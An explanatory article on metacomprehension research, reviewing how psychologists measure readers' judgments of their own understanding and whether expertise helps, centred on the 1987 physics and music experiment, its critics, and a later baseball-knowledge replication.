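# Does expertise help people judge how well they have understood a text?

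## How researchers measure whether readers know what they have understood

Metacomprehension is readers' awareness of how well they have understood a text. It is part of metacognition, which is what people know about their own thinking, and psychologists have measured it in the laboratory since about 1980. It matters in practice because students stop reading a chapter when they believe it is clear, and if they are wrong, they don't learn it.

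People who know a field understand texts in it better than outsiders do, but the evidence conflicts on whether they are also better at judging when they have understood one. Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, reported that students who had taken more physics courses were worse at telling which physics texts they had understood. Researchers later tested this claim again with baseball fans and disputed it. The findings conflict partly because psychologists score self-judgments in several ways, and the same reader can do well on one measure and badly on another.

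### The standard experiment

Most studies follow a design that the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein introduced in 1985. Participants read several texts, predict their test score for each, and then take the tests. The researchers compare the predictions with the scores.

Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, recruited 220 college students who had never taken a geoscience course. Each student read six textbook excerpts of about 950 words, on topics such as cave formation and El Niño. After each excerpt, they predicted how many of five multiple-choice questions they would get right. The questions required inference. For example, one asked under which weather pattern anchovies would thrive off Peru. The El Niño excerpt never mentions anchovies, so students had to combine its information about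 water temperature, air pressure and the rise of deep water. To check that the excerpts contained enough information to answer the questions, the researchers had five people answer them with the texts open, and they got 92% right.

The requirement that tests ask for inferences comes from a theory of reading by the psychologist Walter Kintsch. A reader may retain the exact words of a text, the ideas it states, or a model of the situation it describes, which connects those ideas to what the reader already knew. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, argue that only the last of these counts as comprehension. Someone with a good model of the heart can explain how blood moves through it, which a person who remembers only the sentences may be unable to do. If the test asks only for stated facts, readers who predict their scores are predicting how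 well they will remember the text, not how well they understood it.

That difference matters because people can judge their memory very well. In studies of word pairs, researchers ask people for a judgment of learning, a prediction of whether they will remember a studied item on a later test. Wiley and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which these predictions correlated .93 with their test results. People can check whether they remember a word pair by trying to recall it, but no reader can go through everything that a text implies.

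The timing of the judgment also matters. Readers make a prediction before answering a test question, and a postdiction about an answer they have already given. They have far more information when making a postdiction, such as how long the answer took and how much they guessed.

### Three measures and two readers

Calibration is the general word for how well confidence matches performance, but authors use it for different things. Glenberg and Epstein used it to mean relative accuracy, while later authors often mean absolute accuracy. *How sure am I?* (2026), a study of 407 Italian schoolchildren, uses it for three separate indices.

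Relative accuracy is how well a person's judgments distinguish the texts they understood better from those they understood worse. Absolute accuracy is the average gap between predicted and actual scores, regardless of which is higher, so a smaller number means more accurate predictions. Confidence bias is the average predicted score minus the average actual score, so a positive number means overconfidence.

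For *n* texts, with *p* the predicted score on a text and *s* the actual score:

Absolute accuracy = (sum of |*p* − *s*| over all texts) / *n*

Confidence bias = (sum of (*p* − *s*) over all texts) / *n*

The usual measure of relative accuracy is gamma, a correlation named after the statisticians Goodman and Kruskal. To compute it, one takes every possible pair of texts and keeps only the pairs that differ in both prediction and score. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score, and *D* the number in which it has the lower score. Then:

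Gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and a reader who orders texts at random will average 0. Many recent studies use the Pearson correlation instead. In either case, researchers compute one value for each reader and then average across readers.

Now suppose that an expert and a novice each read four texts in the expert's field, and that five questions test each text.

| Reader | Predicted scores | Actual scores | Gamma | Absolute accuracy | Confidence bias |
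|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Novice | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The expert's predictions are off by one question on two texts and exactly right on the other two, so the average distance is 0.5. The errors cancel, so the bias is 0. Four of the six pairs of texts don't count toward gamma because they tie in prediction or score. The expert orders one of the remaining pairs correctly and the other incorrectly, so gamma is 0. The novice underestimates every score by two questions but orders all six pairs correctly, so gamma is 1.

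Which reader in the table is better calibrated depends on the kind of accuracy measured. The expert has much better absolute accuracy, but the novice has perfect relative accuracy, while the expert's is no better than chance. Absolute accuracy helps a student decide whether to stop studying, because that decision requires a fair idea of the likely score. Relative accuracy helps a student with an hour left choose which chapter to reread. The novice would reread the right chapter first but then go on studying for longer than necessary.

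### How the test itself can mislead

Absolute accuracy depends on readers' scores as well as their judgments. Two readers might predict 4 out of 5 for every text out of habit, without examining their own understanding. The one who knows the field and scores 4 each time would have a bias of 0, while the one who doesn't and scores 2 would have a bias of +2. The ends of the scale also distort the measure, since a reader who answers every question correctly cannot be overconfident.

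If the expert in the table had assigned the same four predictions to the four texts at random, the average distance would still have been 0.5. To achieve good absolute accuracy, this reader needed to know only that scores in this field tend to be 4 or 5. Because experts usually score higher than novices, comparing the two groups on absolute accuracy alone may show little more than the difference in their scores.

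Gamma avoids this problem but has others. It cannot be calculated for a reader who gives every text the same rating, because no pair of texts differs in prediction, so *C* and *D* are both 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens when a reader gets the same score on every text. Wiley, George and Griffin could not use the data of 32 of their 220 students because of unvarying ratings or missing data. Such losses could be awkward in a study of expertise, because an expert who correctly predicts full marks on every text has to be left out of the analysis of relative accuracy.

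Gamma is also unstable when there are few texts. If the expert in the table had answered one more question correctly on the second text, gamma would have risen from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore need many readers to get a reasonably reliable average.

The early experiments made matters worse by testing each text with a single true/false question, which a reader who has understood nothing can guess correctly half the time. Suppose a reader ranks her texts perfectly, and answers 80% of questions correctly on the texts she rates high and 60% on those she rates low. Over a large number of texts, her gamma would be about .45 with one question per text and about .64 with five. Her judgments are equally accurate in both cases, but the one-question test understates their accuracy more.

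Researchers disagree about how far this explains the poor results of the early studies. Wiley and colleagues point to several papers that found higher relative accuracy with more questions per text. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1986), in *Enhancing Calibration*, drew the opposite conclusion from an experiment in which 40 introductory psychology students answered four questions on each text. For each question, students had to pick out an idea that had appeared in the text. When they took the test about twenty minutes after reading, relative accuracy was still indistinguishable from zero. But only twenty students were in that condition, so the experiment could well have missed a modest correlation. On the immediate test, one of the correlations based on all four questions exceeded zero.

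Adding questions to a test helps only if they measure understanding of the text. Wiley and colleagues observe that people can answer some questions about a text's main idea from prior knowledge, or by spotting keywords, without having understood or even read the text. This problem is especially serious when testing experts. A physicist who correctly answers a question about a paragraph on momentum may have learned nothing from the paragraph, in which case her score reflects what she already knew and is a poor check on her judgment of how well she understood the text.

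### How well readers do

The readers in the experiments that follow were students, mostly undergraduates, whom nobody had chosen for their expertise.

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students three short texts each and told them to look for contradictions. In two of the texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other. One passage on politics described unexplained swings in public opinion and then offered an explanation for "this stability". After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

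How often the illusion occurred depended heavily on the text. Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two paragraphs of introduction. The researchers also worded the contradictory detail either as something the reader already knew, as in "this stability", or as a new conclusion. With single paragraphs, the illusion occurred in 6% of cases when the detail was worded as known and 15% when it was worded as new. With the introduction, the figures were 23% and 51%. The researchers' explanation is that readers check a detail against what they have stored only when the wording presents it as known, and otherwise add it without checking.

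In the worst condition, 29 of 47 students missed the contradiction, and 24 of those 29 rated their understanding as high. So did 16 of the 18 who found it. High confidence was almost as common among the students who had failed as among those who had succeeded. This comparison is between people, so it does not strictly measure relative accuracy, but it suggests the same conclusion. The three psychologists suggested that readers assume they understand a text until they notice a problem, such as an unknown technical term.

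In 1985, Glenberg and Epstein used ordinary texts, without contradictions. Their students read 15 one-paragraph texts on various topics, each built around a central principle. For each text, students saw the principle again, rated their confidence in being able to use it, and then judged whether an inference from it was valid. The correlation between confidence and performance, a measure of relative accuracy, did not differ significantly from zero in any of the three experiments. It made no difference whether students gave their ratings straight after each text or at the end, and showing them sample questions did not significantly help.

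In the third experiment, students rated their confidence, answered a question, rated the answer they had just given (a postdiction), and then predicted how they would do on a second question about the same principle. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his reading notes, records the correlations between these ratings and performance as −0.04 for the first prediction, 0.33 for the postdiction and 0.38 for the second prediction. Glenberg and Epstein interpreted this to mean that trying to answer a question gave students evidence that reading alone had not. The first correlation is also hard to blame entirely on the test, since the same kind of true/false question produced a higher correlation once students had tried one.

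Later work has moved the typical figure above zero, though not by much. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies, with 145 separate groups of readers, and found an average relative accuracy of .24 (95% confidence interval .21 to .26). If that figure is treated as a gamma, a reader puts 62 out of 100 pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, give an average of around .27 for adult readers, citing several reviews, including a 2023 meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*, put the usual range at .25 to .27. Two decades earlier,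 Wiley and colleagues had reported a mean of .27 across 25 studies from a single laboratory, so the estimate has changed little.

These averages come mostly from sets of texts on unrelated topics, which limits how well they apply to experts, who do much of their reading within one field. Hildenbrand and colleagues randomly assigned 160 psychology students to read six textbook excerpts, either all from social and personality psychology or from several branches of the subject. Students who read the mixed set showed the usual modest relative accuracy. Relative accuracy was significantly lower among those who read the similar set, and not reliably different from zero. The groups hardly differed in average predictions, average scores, absolute accuracy or confidence bias, and about two thirds of the students in each were overconfident. Because similar texts made it harder for students to tell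 which topics they had understood better, an experiment that finds poor relative accuracy among experts reading in their own field needs a comparison group reading the same texts.

### Why expertise might help, and why it might hurt

One reason to expect experts to judge their own understanding better is that they have a higher standard for it. Someone who knows what a full explanation of inflation must contain will notice when they haven't learned part of it from a paragraph on the subject, while a newcomer doesn't know what to check for. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein thought that people might be worst at detecting their own ignorance in unfamiliar fields. This fits their idea that readers wait for a sign that something is wrong, since people who know less notice fewer contradictions and gaps.

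Experts may also have more attention for checking whether an argument makes sense, because familiar terms and ideas take them little effort. *How sure am I?* gives a similar explanation for why self-judgment improves during schooling. Older pupils no longer struggle with the reading itself and can concentrate on the content. The parallel is only suggestive, however, because schooling is not the same as expertise in a field.

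A counterargument is that experts may mistake familiarity for understanding. Domain knowledge is what a person knows about a field, as measured by a test or by training, while domain familiarity is the person's own sense of how well he or she knows it. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues tested whether readers' confidence comes from familiarity by having three groups of students, 88 people in all, read the same 15 texts. One group rated how familiar the central principle of each text was, another recalled the principle, and the third rated its confidence and took the test. The third group tended to be more confident about the texts that the first group found more familiar, with a correlation of .57 after controlling for the second group's recall. Recall had almost no correlation with confidence after controlling for familiarity (−.03). Familiarity was also a poor predictor of test scores.

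This evidence is limited because the correlations rest on group averages for 15 texts, which cannot show what any individual reader was doing, and because the students were beginners in psychology with no special expertise in the topics. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues also point out that familiarity works quite well as a guide when the texts come from several fields, the reader knows some of those fields much better than others, and the fields that feel more familiar are the ones the reader knows better. A musician who expects to do better on harmony than on thermodynamics will generally be right. But when all the texts are about harmony, they all look familiar, so familiarity does little to help the musician identify the one they have misunderstood.

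## Physics and music students: the 1987 experiment behind the claim

Glenberg and Epstein's 1987 experiment grew out of a conflict between their earlier results and their own experience. The students in their earlier studies could not tell which texts they had understood, but the two psychologists felt that they themselves usually could. They then noticed that they had been thinking mostly of reading in their own fields, whereas the students had read about a mixture of topics, few of which they knew well. Perhaps people can judge their comprehension only in a field they know.

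Alternatively, a musician might know that she understands texts about music better than texts about physics, but not which of the music texts she understands best. Her relative accuracy would then be good when researchers pooled texts from both fields, but poor within each field. If expertise improved her judgment of individual texts, her relative accuracy would be higher among the music texts than among the physics texts.

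### How the experiment worked

Glenberg and Epstein recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, all of whom had taken at least two university courses in physics or in music theory. Some had studied both, so the researchers measured expertise by the number of courses each person had taken in each field, rather than sorting people into experts and novices.

By that measure, few of the participants were experts in the ordinary sense. The 50 students who remained in every analysis had taken an average of 2.56 physics courses (range 0 to 11) and 2.76 music courses (range 0 to 15). Anyone with fewer than two physics courses had taken at least two in music, so the physics novices were music students. The experiment therefore compares students at different stages of a physics education.

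Of the 20 people missing from some or all of the analyses, six had not described their background fully. For the other 14, the researchers could not calculate at least one gamma, for instance because the person had answered every question correctly or had always chosen the highest confidence rating. Those 14 had taken slightly more courses than the rest (an average of 3.14 in physics and 3.36 in music), so the analyses lost some of the more expert participants.

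A graduate student in physics wrote 16 texts, and a graduate student in music theory wrote another 16. Each text was a single paragraph that explained one central principle at the level of an introductory course. Participants read eight physics texts and eight music texts on one day, alternating between the two subjects, and read the other 16 between one and seven days later. They could spend as long as they liked on each page but could not turn back.

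One of the music texts describes the theory of organic unity, which critics used in the early nineteenth century to evaluate compositions. In this theory, a successful piece of music is like a living creature. Every part is essential, none could be replaced by another, and none could stand alone as a successful work. According to the text, the theory doesn't fit most music from before about 1600 or after about 1910, and it is unfair to long forms such as opera.

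Students answered questions only after reading all 16 of the day's texts. For each text they worked through five steps, which the researchers called probes:

1. They predicted, on a scale from 1 to 6, how confident they were of being able to judge an inference about the central principle.
2. They marked one inference as true or false.
3. They rated their confidence in the answer they had just given (a postdiction).
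4. They predicted how well they could judge another inference about the same principle.
5. They marked a second inference as true or false.

One of the inferences about organic unity was that "it is not possible to improve some compositions by deleting specific parts". This follows from the theory because if every part of a successful work is essential, removing one can only do harm. Another was that the theory does not explain why musicians can often perform one movement of a work without the others, which follows because, according to the theory, no part can stand alone. Both statements contain a negative, so a student who understood the paragraph perfectly might still misread a "not" and circle the wrong letter. She could not predict that mistake by judging how well she had understood the text.

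### Poor predictions and good postdictions

Students with more courses in one subject were more confident about texts in that subject and less confident about texts in the other. For each additional physics course, confidence was 0.16 points higher on the physics texts and 0.13 points lower on the music texts. For each additional music course, it was 0.10 points higher on the music texts and 0.08 points lower on the physics texts. Scores also rose with training. The average student answered 79% of the physics questions and 72% of the music questions correctly. For each additional physics course, scores were nearly three percentage points higher on physics and about one and a half points higher on music, so the number of physics courses probably reflected general ability as well as knowledge of physics.

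Within a field, predictions were no better than chance. Gamma averaged .06 for the music texts and .02 for the physics texts, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. To check whether using a single question per text explained this result, Glenberg and Epstein recalculated gamma from the average of both questions and got .06 for music and −.05 for physics.

Postdictions were much more accurate, with an average gamma of .42 for music and .36 for physics. If a student answered correctly on one physics text and incorrectly on another, and was more confident about one of the answers, it would be the correct one about 68% of the time. Students who had taken more courses were neither better nor worse than beginners at recognizing which of their answers were right.

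These students predicted their second answer as poorly as their first, but students in the 1985 experiment had predicted their second answer fairly well after trying a first question.

When the researchers pooled the physics and music texts, predictions were significantly better than chance on both days, with a gamma of .18 on the first and .30 on the second. Glenberg and Epstein argued that this was not just because pooling widened the range of scores. Gamma depends only on the order of the ratings, not their spread, and postdictions about the same answers had been accurate within each field.

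Students' pooled gammas on the first day had almost no correlation with their gammas on the second (−.03). Average confidence was very stable between the two days (.84), and test scores were moderately stable (.37). The researchers concluded that looking for personal traits that correlate with relative accuracy was futile. Yet their main finding links relative accuracy to one such trait, the number of physics courses a person has taken. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the comparison between days combined both kinds of text and the finding about courses concerns the physics texts. But if the same person's gamma can vary so much within a week, differences between people should be interpreted cautiously.

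### What the physics equation implies

The claim that experts judge their comprehension worse comes from a regression, an equation that estimates each student's gamma from the number of courses taken. For the physics texts it was:

Gamma = 0.374 − 0.0213 × (music courses) − 0.1165 × (physics courses)

For a student with the average number of music courses (2.76) and no physics courses, the estimate is 0.374 − 0.059, or about 0.32, which is respectable for this kind of experiment. With the average number of physics courses (2.56), it falls by 0.298 to 0.02, which is no better than chance. With 11 physics courses, the most anyone had taken, it is −0.97.

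A gamma of −.97 would mean that the student put nearly every pair of texts in the wrong order, and the researchers' theory gives no reason to expect that. A physicist who ignored the individual texts would be guessing at their order and would average a gamma of zero. The corresponding equation for test scores has the same problem, since it predicts that this student would answer 102% of the physics questions correctly. A straight line evidently fits the most advanced students poorly.

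Those few students also have a large influence on the line. One student, who had taken 11 physics courses, contributes about a quarter of the variation in physics courses among the 50 students, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average. But that student could not have produced the whole effect, because changing his or her gamma by a full point would move the slope of −0.1165 by only about 0.03.

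The paper's other equations allow comparisons between the two fields and between the first and second predictions. Each row below holds the number of courses in the other field at its average.

| Texts and judgment | No courses in the field | Average number | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, first prediction | .32 | .02 | −.97 |
| Physics, second prediction | .25 | .02 | −.76 |
| Music, first prediction | .13 | .06 | −.24 |
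| Music, second prediction | −.03 | .05 | .43 |

The estimates for physics fall steeply with training for both predictions. In music, the first prediction gets slightly worse with training and the second gets better. That improvement is hard to attribute to musical expertise, because students who had taken more music courses also tended to make better second predictions on the physics texts, by almost as much.

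### Self-classification

To explain these results, Glenberg and Epstein proposed that students were relying on self-classification, rating their own expertise in the field instead of assessing the texts. A physics student who saw a question about momentum would think "I am good at physics" and give a high rating, then give a lower one when the next question was about harmony. Self-classification can predict that physics students will do better on physics than on music, but not which of the 16 physics texts they understood best, because "I am good at physics" applies equally to all of them.

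The main evidence is a simulation. The researchers used the number of courses each of 43 students had taken to calculate one confidence rating for all the physics texts and another for all the music texts. A student with five physics courses and no music courses, for example, would get a rating of 5.33 on every physics text and 4.10 on every music text. These ratings contain no information about how well anyone understood a particular paragraph. Yet their average gamma with the test scores was .22, compared with .20 for the students' own 32 ratings. Students whose simulated ratings predicted their scores well also tended to have real ratings that predicted them well, with a correlation of .57.

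Although the students had read the texts, their ratings were no better than simulated ratings based only on the courses they had taken. This is the most striking result in the paper, but the comparison is not quite fair to the students. The simulated ratings are identical within a field, so their gamma counts only pairs of one physics text and one music text. The students' gamma also included pairs from within a field, where their ratings were close to useless, and those pairs pulled the average down. Mixed pairs made up at least half of the total, which implies that the students' gamma on those pairs alone was above .3. The students probably did know more than their course counts could show. Some of that may still have been self-classification based on better information, since a physics student with ten years of piano lessons would know about the lessons.

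Glenberg and Epstein still had to explain why students' ratings varied within each field. At the end of the second session, they asked the students how familiar each topic was. Familiarity correlated .63 with confidence on average, so students were apparently more confident about topics they recognized. But familiarity predicted the test scores no better than the simulated ratings did (a gamma of .23).

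They used the same idea to explain why postdictions were better. The experience of answering a question is fresher and more specific than a belief about one's talents, so students relied on it instead. Consistent with this, an extra physics course widened the gap in confidence between physics and music texts by 0.29 points when students were predicting, but by only 0.16 when they were rating an answer already given. Students seem to have gone back to self-classification for the second prediction, which the researchers suggested happened because the students saw little connection between one question and the next. The 1985 experiment mixed topics, so students had no such easy rule to use. This would explain why the earlier result was not replicated, but it is an explanation after the fact.

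Self-classification is less successful at explaining the finding that made the paper famous. If everyone classifies themselves, relative accuracy within physics should be near zero for everyone and not decline with training. Glenberg and Epstein therefore suggested that only people who regard themselves as somewhat expert rely on self-classification, while others examine what they have understood. The support for this is the estimate of .32 for students with no physics courses. But the estimate for students with no music courses is only .13, so the physics students were not noticeably good judges of texts outside their field. The suggestion also fits poorly with the simulation, which works by giving people low ratings in the field they have not studied.

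The researchers acknowledged that the setting may also have encouraged self-classification. Participants knew the researchers had chosen them for their courses, and the alternating physics and music texts kept reminding them of what they were and weren't good at. The experiment left open whether people classify themselves in more ordinary conditions without such reminders, as when a physicist spends an afternoon reading physics papers. Later research took up this question with students whose knowledge of baseball varied widely.

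### Familiarity with the field

In a companion paper, *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) extended this explanation to readers in general, arguing that people judge how familiar a subject is rather than what they have learned from a text about it. On this view, thinking of oneself as a physicist is one reason physics might seem familiar. The paper is the published version of the 1986 research in which readers' confidence followed familiarity much more closely than it followed recall. None of its experiments selected readers for expertise.

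That earlier comparison did not show whether readers were responding to their familiarity with the subject or with the particular sentences they had read. To separate the two, Glenberg and colleagues varied how the rating form stated each text's central principle. For half the texts they used the exact wording students had read, and for the other half a paraphrase. Nineteen students rated the exact wording as more familiar, by 5.17 to 4.59 on a six-point scale. Twenty other students rated their confidence, which was almost the same for the exact wording (4.87) and the paraphrase (4.95). Because familiarity with a sentence did not raise confidence, the researchers concluded that familiarity with the subject must be responsible.

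They called this evidence consistent but not conclusive, which seems right. A difference of about half a point in familiarity may be too small to change confidence by an amount detectable in a sample of 20 students. The argument also relies on ruling out familiarity with the sentence, which leaves other possible explanations besides familiarity with the subject.

In the same paper, students answered one practice question on each text, rated their confidence about a coming test, and then took it. The test included the practice question, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated question about the same text. Students did not know that the practice question would be repeated. In the second of three such experiments, with 38 students, confidence predicted performance fairly well on the repeated question (a gamma of .40), but hardly at all on the paraphrase (.08) or the unrelated question (.07). Students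 evidently learned from the practice question how well they could answer that question, but very little about how well they understood the rest of the text.

Glenberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model of these results. It assumes that readers either know an answer or guess, and that when they guess, they believe half the time that they know. If readers know 19% of the answers, the correlation between their confidence and their correctness is .16. If they know 45%, it rises to .31, because a smaller share of their right answers are lucky guesses. The model therefore gives a reason to expect that people who know more will make better postdictions. In the physics and music experiment they did not, and neither paper explains why.

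### The objections

The most detailed criticism came almost twenty years later, when Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) pointed out in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* that Glenberg and Epstein had never tested the claim they are cited for. With each physics course, gamma fell by 0.1165 on the physics texts and rose by 0.012 on the music texts. The difference between these two slopes was significant, but that does not establish that the physics slope differs from zero. Without showing that, one cannot say that physics students get worse at judging physics texts. Glenberg and Epstein also did not report how much of the variation in gamma their equation explained.

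The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. The physics gammas had a standard deviation of .62, and about .58 is left after allowing for the number of courses. The standard deviation of physics courses was 2.38, and their correlation with music courses was −.44. For 50 students, this gives:

Standard error of the physics slope = 0.58 / (2.38 × √49 × √(1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.039

The slope of −0.1165 is therefore about three standard errors below zero, and two is usually enough for statistical significance. By the same method, the number of courses explains about a sixth of the variation in gamma on the physics texts. So the objection is correct about what the researchers reported, but the test would probably have come out in their favor.

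The calculation assumes that gamma is equally reliable for everyone, which is almost certainly false. According to the equation for test scores, a student with five physics courses would miss only about two of the 16 physics questions. Her gamma would then depend almost entirely on how confident she was about two paragraphs, and misreading one "not" could change it completely. The students with the least reliable gammas thus had the most influence on the slope, so the true standard error is probably larger than 0.039.

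The lack of a similar effect in music is a more serious problem. Each music course lowered gamma on the music texts by 0.025, a slope that is only about one standard error below zero by the rough calculation. Jee and colleagues also noted that music courses lowered gamma on the physics texts by almost the same amount, so there was no sign of an effect specific to the field a student had trained in. If expertise in general made people worse judges, it should have done so in both fields. The experiment covered only two fields and found a clear effect only in physics, so something particular to physics students or physics texts could be responsible.

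Jee and colleagues also criticized the measures. Course counts are a crude guide to what people know, and many students had taken only one or two courses. The 1987 researchers had tested understanding of each text with a single true/false question. In academic subjects, people with more knowledge may also be more intelligent or better readers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowledge. Music scores rose with each physics course students had taken, which suggests that this was a problem in the experiment.

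The texts may have been too easy. As Wiley and colleagues had pointed out, a short, simple paragraph has few implications beyond what it states, and a physics student who had taken several courses had probably met most of the principles already. If she understood all 16 paragraphs about equally well, she had few differences in understanding to detect, and a gamma near zero would not mean that she judged her understanding poorly.

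Glenberg and Epstein's best defense is the accuracy of the postdictions, which students made on the same scale and about the same true/false answers. Advanced physics students' postdictions were as accurate as anyone's. If the test had been too crude to measure relative accuracy in people who scored highly, their postdictions should have been less accurate too. This is a good answer to the complaint about single questions, but it doesn't rule out that the advanced students understood all the texts about equally well. A student who did could still make accurate postdictions by noticing, once she had seen a question, that it was confusing or that she was guessing.

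The decline appeared twice, which also counts in the researchers' favor. The students' second prediction was a separate confidence rating, which the researchers compared with answers to different questions. Relative accuracy on the physics texts again fell with the number of physics courses, by 0.092 per course. Because the students and texts were the same both times, this is much weaker evidence than a repetition with new participants, but the decline is less likely to be an accident of the particular questions. Averages from both questions combined would have provided a better test, but the researchers reported them only for the whole group and did not say how they varied with expertise.

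In this sample, students who had taken more physics courses were probably worse at predicting which introductory physics questions they would get right. The evidence is stronger that predictions within a field were no better than chance, but this finding applied to the group as a whole and not specifically to experts.

### From physics students to experts in general

Glenberg and Epstein began to broaden the claim in their own abstract, where they write that "expertise in a domain was inversely related to calibration" without mentioning that this was significant only for physics. They had been more careful in the 1986 report with colleagues, where they summarized the same experiment as showing no relationship between expertise and relative accuracy among the music students and a negative one among the physics students.

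In the introduction to the 1987 paper, Glenberg and Epstein also mixed two kinds of accuracy. As evidence that expertise might not help, they cited Stuart Oskamp's finding that clinical psychologists were overconfident about a case, and James Bradley's finding that students were more confident in their wrong answers on subjects they claimed to know. Those studies concern how high people's confidence is, but the 1987 experiment measured only whether people's ratings put the texts in the right order. If every student had raised every rating by one point, all the gammas would have stayed the same. The researchers could not have calculated a confidence bias anyway, because a rating of 5 out of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular score on a true/false question.

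The psychologists Larry Jacoby, Robert Bjork and Colleen Kelley wrote *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) as a chapter for a National Research Council book on improving human performance. The chapter omits this distinction and describes the 1987 result as showing that "experts were more confident than they should have been". The experiment could not have shown this, because the physics students' scores rose with training along with their confidence, and the data do not show whether their confidence rose too far.

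Jacoby, Bjork and Kelley then generalized from the students to experts of every kind. They concluded that, because experts rely on what they already know, "an expert is even more subject to illusions of comprehension than is a novice". This conclusion treats students with a few physics courses as experts and leaves out the music students, who showed no clear effect. They noted that methodological problems in the early experiments had made readers in general look worse than they were, but did not apply the same caution to the finding about expertise.

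By 2006, Jee and colleagues had counted more than 100 citations of the claim that expertise or familiarity makes people worse at judging their own comprehension. They thought the claim was popular because it was surprising, since experts outperform novices at almost everything else in their field. As far as they knew, nobody had repeated the 1987 experiment.

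## Baseball fans: the experiment that tested the claim again

In 2006, Jee and colleagues repeated the physics and music experiment with baseball as the topic. They thought baseball suited the question because knowing a lot about the game has no obvious connection with being intelligent or reading well. Research on schoolchildren who follow soccer supports the choice of a sport, because it found that knowing a lot about soccer could make up for low general aptitude on soccer-related tasks.

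The team reported the experiment twice, first in a 2006 conference paper covering 98 readers and then in a journal article by Griffin, Jee and Wiley (2009), *The effects of domain knowledge on metacomprehension accuracy*, which covers 101 and adds further tests. The two papers are better counted as one experiment, because most of the participants are probably the same people. The texts and the method were the same, and in 2006 the researchers were planning to add more knowledgeable readers to their existing sample. Chadwick (2023), in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, instead describes the second set of results as a replication of the first.

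### Ten texts and a baseball test

The participants in the 2006 experiment were 114 introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The researchers dropped 13 because their predictions did not vary from text to text, and lost data from three more because of faulty equipment.

Each student read ten texts of about 400 words each, five about baseball and five on other subjects. The baseball texts covered bunting strategy, bats illegally filled with cork, a new batting statistic, the sound of the bat hitting the ball, and curveballs. The other five covered the potato famine, cell division, the extinction of the dinosaurs, electric cars, and heart disease.

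Students first read a practice text on stalactites and answered questions about it, so they knew what kind of test to expect. They then read one set of five texts, and after each one predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly. After the fifth text, they typed short answers to all 25 questions. They repeated the procedure with the other set, and finally took a 45-question test of baseball knowledge.

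This design avoids several weaknesses of the 1987 experiment. Short answers are much harder to guess than true/false ones. The baseball test measures knowledge more directly than a count of courses does. The researchers also tried to write questions that even an expert could answer only after reading the text, so that a fan's score would depend on the text as well as on prior knowledge.

The two sets of texts came in separate blocks, whereas the physics and music texts had alternated in 1987. Glenberg and Epstein had worried that alternating kept reminding students which subject they were good at. But separate blocks may not remove the problem. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) describes people who relied too heavily on their familiarity with a subject when they studied it in a block and made judgments of learning.

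The experts in this experiment were undergraduates who knew baseball well, and few of the 98 students did. The average score on the baseball test was 15 out of 45. Of the 98, 34 scored 5 or less and only 17 scored above 30. The results therefore cover a range from students who knew almost nothing about baseball to keen fans, with most of the evidence coming from the lower half. Baseball is also a hobby, and fans seldom have to prove that they have understood an article about it.

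### Knowledgeable readers were closer to their actual scores

Students who knew more about baseball scored higher on the baseball texts (a correlation of .61) and predicted higher scores (.54). On average, students predicted 2.5 correct answers out of 5 and got 3.1, so they were underconfident. We can use the published averages and correlations to estimate how predictions and scores changed with knowledge, if we assume that both rose in a straight line.

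| Baseball knowledge (out of 45) | Predicted score (out of 5) | Actual score (out of 5) | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| 15 (the average) | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Someone who knew nothing about baseball would have underestimated her score by about 0.7 questions per text, and a keen fan would have underestimated hers by about 0.4. This matches the 2009 conclusion that readers were generally underconfident and that knowledge made them less so.

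Students with more baseball knowledge also had better absolute accuracy, meaning that their predictions were closer to their scores. The correlation was .25 in 2006, and Chadwick gives the 2009 figure as .32. Griffin, Jee and Wiley also controlled for test performance and found that knowledge explained 13% of the variation in absolute accuracy. That is a real advantage for the fans, but it leaves most of the differences between readers unexplained.

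The improvement in bias depended on how difficult the test was. In the table, predictions rise slightly faster with knowledge than scores do. Because everyone was underconfident, this brought the fans' predictions closer to their actual scores. If the questions had been harder, and every student had scored one point lower on each text while predicting the same scores, the person who knew nothing would have been overconfident by about 0.3 questions and the fan by about 0.6. Knowledge would then have seemed to increase overconfidence. Students learning facts have shown more overconfidence in the subjects they know best, so the baseball result should not be taken as a general rule about experts and bias.

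### They were no better at ranking the texts

Knowledge made no detectable difference to relative accuracy. In 2006, the correlation between a student's predictions and scores across the five baseball texts averaged .18. The equivalent gamma was .20, which means students put about 60 out of 100 pairs of texts in the right order. In 2009, the average correlation was .12. Both correlations are low, but the 2006 figure was significantly better than chance, unlike the 1987 figures for predictions within physics and within music.

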